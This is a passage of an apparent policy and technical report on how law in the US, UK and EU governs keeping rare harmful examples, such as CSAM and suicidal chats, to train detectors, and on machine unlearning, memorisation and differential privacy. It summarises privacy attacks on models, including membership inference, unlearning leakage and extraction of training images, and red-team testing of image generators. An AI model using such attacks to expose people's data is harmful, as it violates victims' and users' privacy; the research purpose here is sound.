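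People who build these tools don't seem to have treated the Act as permission to train. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops CSAM detection software, had good reason to notice such a change. Thorn's *The REPORT Act Is Now Federal Law* (2024) praised the longer period for giving police more time but did not mention training detectors. More than a year later, a Thorn engineer told Tech Policy Press that when a model performed badly, the team had to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM. The Act couldn't have ended that dependence, because a provider that keeps an image under it isn't allowed to pass it to Thorn.

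NCMEC's reading is therefore right about storage, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on it for training or testing.

### The STOP CSAM Act of 2026

Congress may soon settle the question. The U.S. Senate's *STOP CSAM Act of 2026* (2026), an amendment that Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin prepared for the annual defence bill, would protect providers that use preserved material for "research and the development and training of tools". The provider would have to act voluntarily, in good faith, and only to improve reports or stop the online sexual exploitation of children. The clause doesn't mention testing, but developing a detector responsibly requires testing it, so an evaluation set would probably qualify.

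The provider would lose this protection if it knowingly made the material available to another organisation, to anyone it didn't employ, or to an employee who wasn't doing the research. That rules out university partners. It also seems to rule out the contractors who do much of the content review for large platforms, so a company might have to hire its own staff to label the images.

The amendment would also delete the REPORT Act's clause on voluntary retention. The amendment's protection for training covers only material that the provider is preserving under section 2258A, and without the voluntary clause, that section would provide for only one year of preservation. A provider could train on an image during that year but would have no clear authority to keep it for the next version of the detector, or to test a 2028 model and a 2030 model on the same images. The current permission to use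 such images for detectors is open-ended but doubtful, and the amendment would make it firm but limit it to a year.

The sponsors wrote an explicit protection, which suggests they saw a gap in current law. This is only weak evidence of what current law means, because legislators sometimes spell out things that are already legal.

*Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) announced in July that a version of the bill was in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill. It was still there on 17 November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). On 4 December Mullin, in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* (2026), expected Congress to vote the following week on a final text that might or might not include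 it. The negotiated version may also differ from the one Grassley and Durbin prepared. Mullin's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the bill as a threat to encrypted messaging, so the training clause could fail because of a dispute over encryption.

### The UK testing defence

In England and Wales, a person charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be one, but expected courts to be sceptical and to ask whether a genuine researcher had any alternative to holding the material. Copying a file may count as making an image, and the defence for that is narrower. The copy must have been necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings. A detector's developer might meet both tests, but wouldn't know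 until a court ruled.

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) introduces advance approval for a different activity, testing AI models. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, gave the Home Office's view that companies wanting to check whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images were either legally blocked or faced significant legal risk. The Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence throughout the UK.

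When the UK Home Office proposed the power in November 2025, its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* described how the system could work. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They could also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The memorandum set no storage period or security standard, leaving both to the regulations and the conditions. Because the regulations would create a defence to very serious crimes, both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The Act therefore protects a tester only once regulations are in force and the tester has an authorisation under them.

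The memorandum defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. Because a detector doesn't create anything, this definition doesn't cover training one on real abuse images or testing a scanner that checks users' uploads.

A detector that works as a filter inside an image generator may be a partial exception. To find out whether the generator can produce CSAM, testers have to try to get images past the filter, and every image that gets through is one the filter missed. The test therefore also measures the filter, but only on newly generated images. Keeping those images to retrain the filter would be a separate activity. The provision that this power replaced expressly covered retaining information in connection with tests, so the drafters had considered the issue, but the regulations will determine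 whether testers can keep anything.

### Exceptions to the EU right to erasure

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase personal data as far as it needs the data for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it
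- legal claims.

A chatbot company facing a lawsuit over a user's suicide can keep the conversation as evidence, but the lawsuit doesn't justify training on it. Large platforms would find it difficult to show that the EU's Digital Services Act required them to keep a particular conversation. The Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to children and to mental health, and a detector is one way to do so, but the platforms choose their own measures.

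The research exception is the most useful to developers. The GDPR's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The argument for keeping examples is also stronger when they are rare, because losing one conversation out of 40 might seriously impair a study, whereas losing one out of 60,000 would not. Researchers must have safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and must use data that no longer identifies anyone if that would serve the purpose. However, a company whose detector checks live traffic is running a product, and a regulator may not accept that the whole operation is research.

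These exceptions only allow an organisation to refuse a request for erasure. It still needs a legal basis for holding the data and, for health data, must also meet one of the extra conditions. A developer that collected self-harm conversations unlawfully can't justify keeping them by calling the project research. The GDPR also doesn't override national bans on possessing CSAM.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

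Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act addresses a narrower problem. Suppose a self-harm detector misses more cases among people of one religion than another. The developer can't discover this without knowing users' religion, which the GDPR treats as sensitive, like health. Article 10(5) lets developers of high-risk AI systems process such data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. They must control access, restrict re-use and keep the data from other parties. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

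"High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Checking uploads or chats for harmful content isn't one of them, so the article doesn't apply to most rare-harm detectors. Even where it does apply, it doesn't permit a developer to keep sensitive data just to improve recall for everyone.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen both laws. One part would extend the permission for correcting bias to AI systems that are not high-risk. This would cover rare-harm detectors, but still only for work on bias. Another part would amend the GDPR to make an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the data from shaping the system's outputs or reaching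 anyone else.

That second change suits a company that picked up some medical records by accident while scraping much of the web. It does little to help the developer of a self-harm detector, who collects sensitive messages on purpose and wants them to shape the outputs. Parliament and the Council had to approve both parts and could change the wording.

### Article 22 of the 2022 proposal

The closest EU text to an exemption for training is Article 22 of the permanent rules on child sexual abuse that the Commission proposed in 2022. It would let hosting and messaging providers preserve information securely for listed purposes, normally for no more than 12 months. A provider under a detection order, an official instruction to scan its service, could also preserve information to make its detection technology more effective and accurate.

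The next sentence of the article cancels most of this by forbidding the provider to store any personal data for that purpose. The provider therefore can't keep images of identifiable children or messages linked to an account. It could keep error counts, score distributions and notes on what kinds of harmless image caused false alarms. These would help it choose a better threshold, but it couldn't train a new classifier on them.

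Even this modest permission may be lost in the negotiations, which are still under way. It applies only to providers that have received a compulsory detection order, and the negotiating position the Council adopted in November 2025 does not include such orders.

### What AI companies allow themselves

No statute specifies how long an AI company should keep a suspicious question about a pathogen. The company sets the period in its own terms, within the limits of privacy law.

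Anthropic keeps consumer chats that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven. Its privacy policy also allows it to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations. US reporting law leaves open whether companies may train on CSAM they have kept, but here the contract with users settles the question for flagged chats. Five years after deleting a chat, the company can still see how highly a detector scored it, but nobody can check whether the score was right.

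Under its 2025 rules for business developers, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers could have zero data retention. Even for those customers, OpenAI kept any image that a scan flagged as possible CSAM so that a person could review it.

Under its 2025 rules for developers, Google kept prompts and outputs for 55 days to look for abuse. For consumers, it kept Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted their history, but separated them from the user's account. Anthropic's two-year rule instead applies to chats that a safety system has flagged. This approach is better suited to collecting rare examples, because a sample of ordinary chats would contain hardly any.

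Since June 2026 Anthropic has also required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. This gives reviewers time to examine a suspicious exchange and compare it with others from the same customer, but it helps much less with training. Suppose a company receives 24 serious requests for help with a biological weapon each year, spread evenly. It would hold about two of them at any time with a 30-day limit, and 48 with a two-year limit. A short general limit therefore leaves enough examples to train a detector only if flagged items can be kept longer.

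### Weighing the exemptions

Training is easiest to justify for CSAM during the year when US providers must store the images for the police. Forbidding training wouldn't remove the victims' images from storage during that time. Training does add risk, because the files are copied into training systems and more employees get access to them. Once the year is over, training may be the only reason the images are still stored, and the provider should have to show that they improve the detector enough to justify keeping them.

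Security rules could reduce the risk, but the current ones are uneven. Contractors that store CSAM for NCMEC must use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, undergo an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems found. Providers don't have to be audited. Contractors also lose their legal protection if they are negligent, while providers lose theirs only for much worse conduct. NIST's framework describes broad security goals and leaves organisations to decide how to meet them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a provider's storage is consistent with it. Pfefferkorn welcomed the framework as basic good practice for such sensitive files, which is reasonable for storage. If Congress also allows providers to train on the files, it would make sense to hold providers to the contractors' rules.

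A provider's archive also contains material reported by mistake. Pfefferkorn points out that providers face heavy fines for failing to report, now up to $1 million, but are mostly immune if they report something lawful, so they have an incentive to report anything doubtful. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father whom Google had reported over photos of his young son taken for a doctor. The police cleared him. Under current law, a provider in that position must preserve the pictures for at least a year. Cleared images like these are useful for training, but the family would have good reason to object to that use.

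Stored data can also be put to uses that the organisation keeping it never planned. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Even if a company promises to use an archive only for safety research, a judge in an unrelated case can still demand the files.

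Offenders might also exploit an exemption. In the debate over letting companies test image generators, Tech Policy Press reported a fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to get legal cover for making CSAM. Pfefferkorn proposed protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. The STOP CSAM Act's rule for training is stricter because it excludes contractors. That makes misuse of the exemption less likely, but it favours large companies that can afford to do everything in-house.

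The three harms differ more in how much keeping examples affects speech than in the risk of a breach. Keeping abuse images for longer discourages little worth protecting, apart from family photos like the father's. Keeping conversations discourages more, because many of the flagged ones are innocent and a company has to store a lot of surrounding text to make sense of them. Pfefferkorn raised this concern about the REPORT Act, which also made providers report the enticement of children. To recognise enticement, a provider may have to scan whole conversations, and it may report two teenagers flirting.

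For self-harm, the harm done when people stop confiding is hard to measure, because nobody can count the messages they decided not to send. But two years is a long time for a company to keep someone's account of a crisis. A service could ask for permission to keep it some weeks later, when the user is better able to consider the request. It would collect fewer examples, and probably fewer from the people most at risk, since some of them will have stopped using the service or won't want to be reminded.

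## Must the trained detector be changed or destroyed too?

A company can still run a detector after deleting the training files it was required to delete, but whether it may legally do so depends on which law applies. Under EU privacy law, it depends on whether anyone could extract personal data from the model. US regulators have made companies destroy models built on data the companies obtained or used unlawfully. No court appears to have decided the question for detectors trained on CSAM.

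### When a model contains personal data

The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data. Some developers have argued that a detector's parameters, or weights, are only numbers and identify nobody. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a common position. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

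According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, regulators must judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data was used to create it, or extract their personal data by querying it. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* says the assessment should cover deliberate attacks as well as accidental leaks to ordinary users.

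If a detector is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, so a person whose conversation the company has erased can't demand a change to the weights. If it isn't anonymous, the right to erasure can extend to the model. A company that trained on data unlawfully faces a bigger risk, because the opinion lists deleting the model among the measures a regulator may order.

The opinion is least helpful for self-harm detectors. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion does not cover special category data, which includes health data. The anonymity test presumably applies to suicidal messages in the same way. But the board gave no guidance on what to do with a model trained on health data that its developer had no right to use.

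In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to people, but not for a recipient that can't. The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would write a similar idea into the GDPR. A detector's weights might then be personal data for the developer who holds the training conversations, but anonymous for a charity that downloads the detector.

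### US orders to destroy models

The FTC has reached several settlements like the one that required Everalbum to delete models trained on its users' photos. In 2022 the agency required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required something similar of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

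The Rite Aid order is the closest precedent for a rare-harm detector, because Rite Aid's system also searched for a few wrongdoers among many innocent people. The company had to delete its algorithms even though preventing theft was a legitimate aim. However, all these orders were settlements that each bound one company and responded to unlawful conduct. None involved a company that had collected data lawfully and was later asked to erase some of it. A chatbot company in that position has a good argument for keeping its detector, but one that trained on conversations it had promised to delete does not.

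### Weights trained on CSAM

Possession laws ban images, so the question under them is whether a detector's weights count as an image. US federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and the law of England and Wales defines photographs similarly. A compressed photo clearly qualifies, but a detector's weights would qualify only if someone could turn them back into an abuse image.

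In November 2025, two courts hearing copyright cases considered whether AI models contain copies of their training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store copies of the photos used to train it. Neither ruling settles how a criminal court would treat a model trained on CSAM, but in both cases, showing that the developer had trained on the works was not enough to prove that the model contained copies of them.

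That reasoning favours researchers who used the NudeNet classifier without holding its training images. The classifier's weights are hard to describe as a copy of any abuse image in its training data. The argument for withdrawing a model is stronger when the model can produce images. After finding CSAM in LAION-5B, Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

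### What a detector can reveal

A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular item was in a model's training set. The attacker needs a copy of the item and submits it to the model. Models tend to give more confident answers about items they trained on, so an unusually confident answer is evidence that the model trained on it. To learn what counts as unusual, the attacker can train similar models with and without known items and compare their scores.

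The damage from a successful attack depends on which harm the detector is for. Someone who tests whether an abuse image was in the training data already has the image, so the result reveals little more about the victim, although an offender could learn which images a hotline knows about. With a self-harm detector, an employer or former partner who has a copy of someone's message could discover that a company had filed it among suicidal conversations.

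Removing an example from a trained model can even leak information about that example. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack on models that have removed an item. The risk is greatest when the attacker can query both the old and new versions. If their outputs for a message differ sharply, that message was probably the one removed. A rare positive example is likely to be more exposed than a typical harmless one, because removing it changes the model more.

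In reconstruction, an attacker goes further and tries to recover the training items themselves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, recovered recognisable training images from classifiers, but each classifier had learned from only 500 tiny pictures, such as images of handwritten digits or clothing. This doesn't show that the attack would work on a detector trained on a much larger collection, like the Polish hotline's.

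A classifier usually reveals less about its training images than an image generator does, because it reduces a whole picture to a few scores and training rewards it for ignoring details that don't help to separate harmful from harmless. An image generator has to produce every pixel. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion by prompting it many times with captions from its training data.

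This advantage is smaller for a text detector built on a language model, which can generate text and may have memorised some of its training text. An attacker can learn much less from a company that returns only a yes or no than from one that publishes the detector's weights.

### Retraining from scratch

If a detector has to change, the most reliable method is to train a new model without the forget set, meaning the examples whose influence must be removed. Machine unlearning tries to reach the same result faster. Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines success as producing the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the forget set.

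Exact methods meet this standard by design, while approximate methods try to come close. In practice, researchers compare a model's predictions with those of a retrained model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, looks for similar predictions on both the deleted and the remaining items.

A detector can still flag an image after the image's influence on it has been removed, because a model never trained on that image might recognise it from similar ones. Forcing the detector to miss the deleted image would be a failure and would help the image circulate again.

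Retraining is often practical for a detector, though it takes an enormous amount of computing power for the largest language models. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, retrained an image classifier on about 50,000 small pictures in 26 minutes with one graphics processor. Detectors that start from a network already trained on public data need to repeat only the final stage, fine-tuning. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) suggests using data that may need deleting only in that stage. A company could then collect a month's erasure requests and retrain once.

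The bigger obstacle to retraining is that the other examples may be gone. Suppose a chatbot company deletes flagged conversations after two years, and in January 2026 it trains a detector on examples from 2024 and 2025. In January 2027 a user asks it to erase a conversation from December 2025. The company has already deleted the 2024 examples, so retraining to remove one conversation would leave it with only about half of the original examples. Newer ones might or might not make up for the loss.

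*Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to change a model without access to the remaining data. But approximate methods generally need the data being forgotten, so a company has to run them before it destroys the files.

### Why sharding suits rare harms badly

The best-known exact method is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to limit how much of a model each example can affect:

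1. The developer splits the training data into separate groups, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Each model receives its shard in smaller slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model before adding each slice.
3. The finished models vote on new items, or the developer averages their scores.
4. When someone deletes an example, the developer returns the affected model to the last copy saved before that example and retrains from there. The other models stay as they are.

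With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed 8 items from a model of shopping data 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 items from a model that reads house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the speed-up was only 1.36 times. The right label was among the model's five best guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, mainly because each shard contained too few examples of each class.

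Starting from a network trained on ImageNet greatly reduced the problem. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, splitting the data into 10 shards lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. But each shard still had about 50 examples of every class.

If a developer divides a detector's 60 positive examples evenly among 20 shards, each shard's model gets three. Random assignment would leave about one shard, on average, with none (20 × 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.9).

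Voting can't be relied on to make up for such weak models. Suppose each of 20 models catches 40% of harmful items and makes mistakes independently of the others. Requiring a majority of at least 11 votes would then catch only 13%. The developer could instead flag anything that receives a single vote. But if each model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could reach 2%. That would mean up to about 200,000 false alarms in 10 million messages, compared with 10,000 for a single detector.

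One request may also affect many shards. If 12 of the 60 images show the same survivor, random assignment would spread them over about nine shards. Bourtoule and colleagues propose grouping the data that people are most likely to delete, and a developer could put each survivor's images in a single shard. But all the positive examples are likely to need deleting, and putting all 60 in one shard would leave the other 19 models with no examples of the harm.

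The time saved also shrinks as deletions accumulate. With 20 shards, deleting one item means retraining on about 5% of the data, while deleting a batch of 60 scattered items means retraining on about 95%. These figures don't count the benefit of slices.

Later variants don't remove the shortage. *SAFE* (2023) lets models share a "safe" shard of data that nobody is likely to delete. This shard could hold harmless public images, but few real positive examples would qualify. *IDSISA* (2026) uses models from unaffected shards to teach the affected one, which can't help much if each of those models was trained on three examples. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection Using Multi-Shard SISA* (2026) describes a security detector with 2,000 samples, half of them ransomware, so each model had about 50 positive examples even with 20 shards. Koch and Soll (2023), in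 *No Matter How You Slice It*, concluded that SISA disadvantages minority classes, and a rare harm is an extreme case of a minority class.

### Changing the weights directly

Approximate methods adjust the existing model. Influence-based updates estimate how the weights would have turned out without a given item *z*:

θ_new ≈ θ + (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

Here θ stands for the current weights, *n* for the number of training items and ℓ for the model's error on *z*. The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the average error over all training items curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the update small in directions that would quickly make the model's other answers worse.

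*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the Hessian as the main difficulty. For a model with a million weights, it has a trillion entries. Shortcuts can reduce accuracy. The paper cites one that lowered a simple digit classifier's accuracy by more than 10% after removing 0.5% of the data. The formula also assumes that the change is small, which is reasonable when removing one of 60,000 digit images but may not be when removing ten of 60 positive examples.

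Gradient ascent leaves out the Hessian and moves the weights directly towards larger errors on the forget set. Liu and colleagues warn that this can "over-forget", so they add a correction based on the remaining data. Another method, random labelling, trains the model on the deleted items with random answers. A developer can also continue training on the remaining items and hope that the deleted items' influence fades.

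Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In *Learn to Unlearn*, Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) consider it nearly impossible to tell from a model's outputs alone whether approximate unlearning has happened. A regulator would probably need to inspect the company's training records.

### Damage to similar examples

A detector's developer has particular reason to worry about how unlearning affects the items most like the deleted ones, because they include the other positive examples. Dolgova and Stich measured this effect using CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. They deleted half of the couch images in one experiment and 90% in another. They ran each unlearning method five times and compared the results with those of a model retrained without the deleted couches. The table shows the percentage of couches that each model recognised. "Kept" couches remained in the training set,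 and "new" couches were test images.

| Method | Kept, 50% deleted | New, 50% deleted | Kept, 90% deleted | New, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 49.6 | 98.8 | 17.8 |
| Further training on kept images | 95.2 | 58.6 | 92.0 | 39.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 16.0 |
| Influence-based update | 74.6 | 32.0 | 17.6 | 10.8 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 97.4 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 9.4 |

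After 90% of the couch images were deleted, even a model retrained on the remaining images recognised few new couches, so the damage from unlearning is the additional loss compared with retraining. When half the couch images were deleted, the influence-based update recognised 32.0% of new couches, compared with 49.6% for retraining. Its accuracy across all 100 classes was 71.5%, compared with 72.1% for retraining, so overall accuracy barely reflected the loss. In a separate test on oak trees, the same method recognised no new oak trees, whereas retraining recognised 57.3%.

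A higher recognition rate isn't always better. The model trained further on the kept images recognised more new couches than the retrained model did, but in the 50% experiment it also recognised 79.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. The further training had probably not removed much of the deleted images' influence.

Dolgova and Stich also explain mathematically why the damage concentrates near the deleted items. In a simple linear model, gradient ascent on one deleted item adds an error to each remaining item that grows with the square of the similarity between the two. For items of equal length in the model's internal representation, the added error is about nine times as large at a similarity of 0.9 as at 0.3.

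Their own method, Local Teacher Distillation, tries to limit this damage. It trains a small model on the 1,000 kept images most similar to the deleted ones. The main model then learns the small model's predictions for the deleted images instead of random labels. In both experiments, this method's results on couches were the closest overall to those of retraining. But when 90% of the couch images were deleted, it recognised 9.4% of new couches, little more than half the share that retraining achieved. Rare harms provide even fewer similar examples to learn from than the 50 couch images left in that test.

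*Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports that a model performs worse for a group when most of the deleted data comes from that group. A self-harm detector could therefore become less reliable for teenagers if they made most of the erasure requests.

### Influence that survives in near-duplicates

Xu and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which unlearning removes too little. Each of their image collections contained three target images, five altered copies of each target and 482 other pictures. They removed a target, retrained the classifier from scratch and tried to reconstruct the missing image. The reconstruction still resembled the target when the altered copies remained, but not when the collection had no such copies.

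For text, they used 50 questions and answers on harmful subjects, such as sabotaging a neighbour's car, with 50 rewordings of each. They fine-tuned language models on these and 2,450 other examples, then applied eight approximate unlearning methods. After all but one of these methods, a Llama model with one billion parameters still answered the reworded questions better than it had before fine-tuning. The remaining method damaged the model's basic ability to answer them.

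Xu and colleagues regard the image result as a failure of retraining itself. Bourtoule and colleagues define retraining as the standard of success, so by their definition it can't fail. They disagree about whether a model should forget only the contribution of one file or all the information that file had in common with other files.

Xu and colleagues' remedy for images is to remove the near-duplicates as well. After they removed all five copies of a clothing image, the reconstruction no longer resembled it, and overall accuracy was only 0.5% lower than after removing the target alone. However, a rare-harm detector needs similar examples to recognise the next case. Removing them to make forgetting more complete would sacrifice the knowledge that Dolgova and Stich try to protect.

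None of these experiments tested a detector for CSAM, weapons requests or suicidal messages. They show how unlearning can go wrong, but their percentages don't predict how much a real detector would lose. Gutfeter and colleagues did find many near-duplicates in a hotline's collection, which is one relevant similarity to Xu and colleagues' data.

The conflict is easier to resolve when developers ask whose data each example is. If a survivor has a right to have one image removed from a detector, the same reasoning normally covers the next frame of the same video, so the developer should put both in the forget set. But if two strangers describe the same suicidal plan in almost the same words, erasing one person's message is no reason to remove the other's. A detector that still recognises the plan isn't necessarily revealing anything about the person whose message was erased.

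Matching a retrained model is therefore the more sensible standard for detectors, provided the forget set includes everything about the person concerned. Custodians that have identified a victim may be able to assemble such a set, but a platform that has only scattered, anonymous uploads often can't.

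## How much reliability is lost when rare examples go?

The loss depends as much on which examples are deleted as on how many. A detector can often lose half of a large, repetitive collection with little effect, but it can also stop recognising one kind of harm when a single example is deleted. Researchers have measured these effects on ordinary photos, tweets and census records. None of those experiments deleted examples from a detector for CSAM, weapons requests or suicidal messages, so the results show how the loss can arise but not how large it would be for these harms.

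### Why a single example can matter

Most classes contain many subtypes. Pictures of birds, for instance, differ in species, camera angle and background. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern researchers call a long tail. Suicidal messages probably follow this pattern too. Many writers say openly that they want to die, while a few rely on a song lyric, a private code or a language that hardly appears in the detector's training data.

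Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model can't get close to the best possible accuracy on such data without memorising single examples:

1. In a long-tailed collection of *n* examples, many subtypes appear exactly once.
2. The other examples often look too different to help with such a subtype, so the model has to memorise the label of the one example it has.
3. Memorising pays off if the subtype comes up again. A subtype that makes up about 1/*n* of all cases will do so regularly, whereas a freak item or a labelling mistake will not.
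4. One example isn't enough to tell these two situations apart. A model that is to catch the subtypes that recur must therefore memorise the useless items as well.

Feldman measures memorisation of an example by comparing how often models classify it correctly when trained with and without it. If the rates are 95% with the example and 20% without it, its memorisation score is 0.75.

A model can lose a lot of accuracy if it does not memorise rare examples. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only example of their subtype. A model that failed to fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable.

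Deleting such an example has much the same effect, because the model then has nothing to memorise. Suppose a detector has 60 positive examples: 30 of one common type, two each of ten rarer types, and one each of ten very rare types. If its developer deletes half of them at random, about 15 examples of the common type remain, which may well be enough. But on average, five of the ten very rare types lose their only example, and two or three of the ten rarer types lose both of theirs.

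The theory assumes that a model learns little about one subtype from the others. With real data it may learn more, and deleting rare examples would then do less harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of features. A single message containing an unusual code word might then help a detector with many other messages that use the word, and deleting that message would weaken detection of more than one subtype.

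### How much one image affects another

Testing the theory directly would mean retraining a model many times without each example, which for 50,000 images takes millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. About 2,800 models therefore saw any given image during training, and the other 1,200 did not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on a test image shows how much the training image influences the models' predictions for that test image.

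They did the same with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained 2,000 models on ImageNet. They then looked for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Collection | Test images strongly affected | Share of all test images | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
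| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Finally, they removed all the influential images from CIFAR-100 (at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images) and trained new models. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76% to 73.5%. Almost all of the overall drop in accuracy came from the affected images.

Feldman and Zhang chose those test images because they depended on particular training images, so the fall to 45% is not typical. More than 90% of the CIFAR-100 test images did not depend on particular training images in this way. Almost none of the MNIST test images did, since digits vary little and each has thousands of examples. A detector for a fairly uniform harm should be similarly robust.

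When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or photos taken together. Losing such a training image would still hurt a CSAM detector, because hash matching wouldn't find a new photo from the same series. In most influential pairs, the effect was smaller, and the photos usually looked similar but came from different sets.

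*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on three language tasks. Removing the most strongly memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which is evidence that the effect isn't specific to photo collections.

### What differential privacy costs rare groups

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training a detector that never depends much on any one example. Differential privacy guarantees this mathematically. Its strict form ensures that removing one example changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. An attacker can then learn little about whether a particular message was in the training data, and deleting the message later would hardly change the detector.

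But the guarantee also limits what the detector can learn from a rare example. Suppose a detector trained without a certain message would recognise messages of that kind 5% of the time. With ε = 1, adding the message to the training data can raise this to at most 13.6% (5% × 2.72). A second example of the same kind raises the limit to about 37%, and a third raises it above 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out perfect recognition. The limit therefore doesn't constrain what the detector can learn about types with hundreds of examples.

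The usual training method further reduces reliability on rare types. It shrinks, or "clips", any example's contribution that exceeds a set size, then adds random noise to the total. A detector tends to be badly wrong about rare examples, so their contributions are large and lose the most from clipping. Because there are so few of these examples, the noise can outweigh what remains of their contributions.

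Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this pattern in images and text. For example, a model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. In an experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on the underrepresented one. On two sets of census records, however, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. The loss depends on both a group's size and how hard its members are to classify.

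Other private methods may harm small groups less. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy and fairness in machine learning, reports this for a method called PATE at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on labels for a final model. A developer with 60 positive examples would have to divide them among the teachers, so each teacher would have too few, as with sharding.

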